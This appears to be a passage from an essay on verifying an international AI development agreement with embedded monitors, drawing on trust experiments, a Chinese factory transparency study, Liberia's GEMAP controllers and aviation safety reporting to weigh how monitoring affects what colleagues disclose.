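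A stricter monitor would presumably also search harder. Suppose she finds a tenth of the withheld facts at 10 per cent and four-tenths at 40 per cent. Her total knowledge still falls, from 82 facts (80 + 2) to 52 (20 + 32). To get back to 82, she would have to find 62 of the 80 facts that her colleague now withholds, or more than three-quarters.

It is unrealistic to use the same h for every fact. If a report would end the colleague's career, h might be 1,000, and he would stay silent unless m were below 1 per cent. Even a very relaxed monitor will therefore seldom hear a confession in casual conversation. A strict monitor mainly misses harmless facts, such as how long a test normally takes or which job labels are routine, and she needs those to recognise a breach.

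By contrast, a colleague who wants the breach to come out has reason to risk talking to the monitor only if she is likely to report what he tells her. He won't confide in a monitor known for letting things go, which is a good reason not to make m as small as possible.

### Experiments on distrust

Monitoring might also make people less willing to work hard for a partner. Falk and Kosfeld tested this with pairs of strangers in *Distrust* (2004; final version published 2006). One person, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

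A purely selfish agent gives nothing unless forced to, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. Most principals left the agent free. They were generally right when the minimum was one of the two lower ones, because agents then gave less on average under control. The minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the lost generosity. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. They also believed, correctly, that principals who imposed a minimum expected less from them.

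Later results were weaker. *Hidden Costs of Control* describes three repetitions of the versions with the lower minimums, using 364 student subjects. The results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still put some agents off, but the effect was mostly small, and usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal. The subjects' answers to the original study's questionnaire about imaginary workplaces did not show the same conflict. People may therefore say that monitoring would spoil their motivation and then work almost as hard under it. A host's engineers could complain bitterly about a resident inspector without the programme slowing down much.

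How the control comes about also seems to matter. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in similar experiments that people reacted less badly to a minimum that did not single them out. In an AI programme, a rule both partners wrote before anyone had reason for suspicion should cause less resentment than an inspector who arrives after an argument.

These games provide evidence about generosity. But because they involve strangers who meet once and have nothing to hide from each other, they are only weak evidence about whether a colleague of two years will explain a suspicious log.

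### Behind a curtain in a Chinese factory

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Harvard researcher Ethan Bernstein studied concealment directly at a mobile phone factory with 14,000 workers in southern China. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, and hats of different colours showed everyone's job. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers at the site knew who they were. During breaks, the students went to an office on another floor to record what they had seen, and they completed about 800 hours of observation.

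The students' new colleagues soon taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, and told them to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came near. For example, workers were supposed to fix each bar-code sticker to its cover on a circuit board and then scan it. Instead, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, and one student judged their way of applying them at least four times faster. When visitors came, lines with more workers than the rules allowed sent the extra ones to a rest area. One line's whiteboard showed that the workers had met their target exactly, hour after hour, because somebody wrote down 240 units whatever count the computer showed.

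The workers had little to gain from cheating, since the factory paid them a flat rate per shift. They left the suggestion boxes empty, and told the students that managers did not understand how the line really ran and that explaining a better method took more effort than hiding it. The open floor made hiding easier because workers could see a manager coming from far away.

Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible on a second visit, until a worker remarked that they could produce much more with curtains all round. He tried her idea for five months on two lines chosen at random from 16. The curtained lines went from 216 good units an hour to 240, while the others stayed close to 219. That is an improvement of about 11 or 12 per cent, though estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines are lower, at around 7 per cent. Bernstein found a clear gain with every method he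 tried. Output also rose on the night shift, where workers thought the curtain was there for the day shift, so the gain probably didn't come from workers feeling special.

Workers attributed it in roughly equal parts to solving small problems as they arose, trying out ideas before having to defend them, and avoiding interruptions. Embedded staff also cause interruptions. If six evaluators each take an hour a week from each of ten engineers, the host loses 60 hours a week, equivalent to one and a half full-time engineers.

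The factory's managers still had some oversight of the workers behind the curtain. They could walk in, and computers still counted every unit. Analysts noticed the higher output within about a month and came to see what was different. An AI programme could copy this by metering a cluster's chips and recording every training run while letting engineers argue about failed experiments without an observer.

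The study is less reassuring about hidden breaches. Most of the secrets the students found were useful shortcuts, but the same lookouts also protected the false whiteboard and the workers' habit of wearing one glove instead of two. The students learned so much because nobody knew they were observers. A partner in an AI programme cannot copy that method without spying, and an openly embedded person should expect to be treated more like the visiting customer, at least for the first few months.

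### How monitoring can build trust

In other studies, observation has improved performance, learning or knowledge sharing. Bernstein cites several in a later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*. One of them, by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti, found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague could see them. Being watched by a colleague is very different from being watched by a foreign government, but the studies show that observation need not reduce effort.

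Monitoring can also help an honest host show that it is keeping the agreement, which it could otherwise only assert. Suppose the sending party thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the host is honest, and its embedded person would have a 50 per cent chance each year of noticing a continuing breach. After three years without a finding, the estimated chance that the host is honest rises to 97 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³)). If the yearly chance of noticing a breach were only 10 per cent, the estimate would rise to 85 per cent. A host that wants to be believed therefore has a reason to give the monitor enough access to detect a breach.

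An offer to admit monitors is also some evidence that a partner is honest. Monitoring interrupts any host's work, but a host that is cheating risks exposure as well, so it has more reason not to make the offer. The offer is much weaker evidence if the host can decide later what the monitors see.

Trust that grows this way may depend on the monitoring. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found in experiments that people who cooperated under a binding contract often attributed the other side's good behaviour to the contract, and trusted each other less once it was gone. Two governments might likewise trust the inspectors after five years without a violation but still not trust each other. That would be a good result for an AI agreement, provided both governments keep the inspectors in place.

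### Co-signing the cheques in Liberia

Liberia tried a much stricter form of embedding, in which the outsiders could block payments. After its civil war ended in 2003, officials in the transitional government looted so much public money that the country's donors became alarmed. In 2005 the government agreed to the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). According to the consultancy IDG, the other parties included the US aid agency USAID, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and the European Union.

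USAID's part of the programme placed foreign financial controllers in four state bodies that collected a lot of money: the ports, the main airport, the petroleum company and the forestry authority. An adviser in the budget office had similar powers. Each payment needed a controller's signature, which the controller could refuse if the payment lacked a receipt, broke the procurement rules or was not in the budget. *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the controllers considered the signature less important than the rules and manuals they wrote, but that they could not have introduced those without it. For instance, they moved salaries from cash to bank accounts, which made it harder to pay workers who did not exist.

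The controllers largely avoided the problem of the silent colleague because anyone who wanted money needed their signature and had to bring them the paperwork. They also had a good deal to offer the staff, so b in the calculation above was unusually large. They taught accounting and computing, and the same controller who approved the vouchers wrote the requirements for better jobs. But Cohen and colleagues note that a fraudulent voucher could still arrive with all the right documents and signatures, and only someone who knew about the fraud could have warned the controller.

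The results look good. Liberia's government revenue rose by 37 per cent in 2006, after the government began collecting taxes through banks. Forestry income was $551,000 in the 2008/09 financial year and was on course for $12 million the next year. Fuel tracking saved more than $9.5 million in a year, and the budget reached the legislature on time in 2009 and 2010 for the first time in decades. Controls did not slow payments in the finance ministry, where new software cut voucher processing from weeks to days. Mining companies also bid more than expected, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to greater confidence in how the government awarded contracts. Monitoring created trust in this case, although among outside investors rather than the people the controllers were watching.

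It is hard to say how much of this the controllers caused, because Liberia also had a newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, and a recovering economy, and there was no similar country without controllers to compare it with. The 37 per cent came from the bank payments and other measures, not from co-signing. Liberia also improved from 150th to 97th in Transparency International's ranking of perceived corruption between 2007 and 2009, but the 2009 score is based on only three surveys. USAID paid for both the programme and the evaluation.

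Controllers often clashed with the heads of the state companies, some of whom had profited from the old system. A powerful manager could sometimes get a controller replaced, but more often Johnson Sirleaf's support settled the matter, and either the manager moved to another post or both manager and controller left. One controller left early after a conflict of interest over a software purchase, rather than face possible charges, so partners who give an embedded person a veto also need someone to audit that person.

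Many Liberians saw foreign signatures on their government's payments as a loss of sovereignty. Cohen and colleagues think a better information campaign would have avoided some of this, which seems optimistic. A campaign could explain why the controllers were necessary, but the complaint was accurate, because Liberian officials could not spend some of their government's money without a foreigner's consent. The evaluation's other suggestion, that future programmes should be more locally inspired and managed, addresses the complaint better.

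The other main complaint was that the programme trained people too late. More than 1,800 people received some training, nearly all of it on the job, because the controllers needed staff who could do particular tasks immediately. The staff had hoped for courses that would help them get better jobs, but formal courses began only in the programme's last year. Ministries still seemed overwhelmed in 2010, and an adviser who drafted communications policy had no Liberian counterpart to continue his work.

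Even so, the handover went fairly well. Liberian controllers took over the signatures in September and October 2009, and reviewers found no serious backsliding over the next six months. The main review came from the contractor that had managed the controllers, though the evaluators checked some of it themselves. Six months is also a short time to judge whether a country has kept its new habits.

### Separating advisers from inspectors

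Liberia's government soon dropped the foreign expert's right to co-sign at the mining ministry and kept him as an adviser, with no way to stop a payment. He seems to have been useful in that role. He helped review 44 contracts and licences, and the government cancelled five of them. It also renegotiated a large iron ore deal on better terms. In May 2010, however, the campaign group Global Witness reported that Liberia's auditors were worried about unaccounted spending and secretive awards of mining concessions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the ministry's lack of GEMAP-style financial controls might explain the concern about spending.

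A partner can separate advice from monitoring by sending an adviser who does not report back and an inspector who does. Adams and Ferreira compare companies where one board does both jobs with companies that have a separate board for each. With separate boards, the chief executive can take advice from one without making the other a better informed monitor, so tough supervision does less to reduce the good advice he gets.

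American aviation has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but their warning had not gone beyond their own company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report their mistakes, which many were reluctant to do because the FAA could also punish them. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

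In an AI programme, the adviser might help the host's engineers fix faults in training while an inspector checks logs and safety tests, much as OpenAI has Goodfire help its engineers and Apollo test its claims. In the example with 100 facts, an adviser who never reports would hear nearly all of them, while a person doing both jobs could report 12 or 13 at best. A sending party that cares only about detection therefore gains from splitting the jobs if the inspector can find at least 13 facts without the engineers' help. If it also wants the joint work to succeed, splitting them is attractive even when the inspector finds somewhat fewer.

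The split requires two experts, and the host has to believe that they do not talk to each other. It also puts the adviser in an awful position if an engineer tells her about a secret training run. The agreement could copy the aviation rule and have her report any grave breach on a short list that everyone has seen in advance. Engineers would then hide those breaches from her, but they would probably have done so anyway.

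### Limiting reports and sharing the burden

A partner that can spare only one expert could instead limit what she reports. If ten of the 100 facts are on the agreed list, m is zero for the other 90, and colleagues have no reason to withhold them from her. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) describes a similar approach in open workplaces, where exposed employees hide anything unusual they do and sometimes stop experimenting, and some organisations have responded by setting up zones of privacy.

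The list works only if colleagues believe that she keeps to it, which is another reason to give the host a copy of each report. The list also does not protect colleagues from punishment by their own employer, which some OpenAI staff reportedly feared after the three dismissals.

A fixed list misses unforeseen breaches, so separating the roles is better if the partners have enough experts and expect the technology to change quickly. But the list suits a smaller programme with a few countable obligations, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

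Placing people on both sides is useful with either arrangement. A host with its own engineers in the partner's laboratory can hardly call the partner's engineers an insult, and it has a reason to treat them well, as the Americans had with the Soviet inspectors in Utah. GEMAP lacked this reciprocity, since Liberians did not co-sign payments in Washington. The exchange can still be unequal when both sides send the same number of people. If one partner's models are a year ahead, its visitors will learn little while the other side's learn a lot, and it may ask for tighter limits or some payment in return.

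The partners could also start overlooking each other's lapses. A government that knows its own laboratory has missed a safety test may ignore a similar lapse by the other side, hoping for the same treatment in return. Both sets of monitors would keep reporting no problems. To make this arrangement harder to sustain, the partners could send every finding to a reviewer from a third country who has no laboratory to protect.
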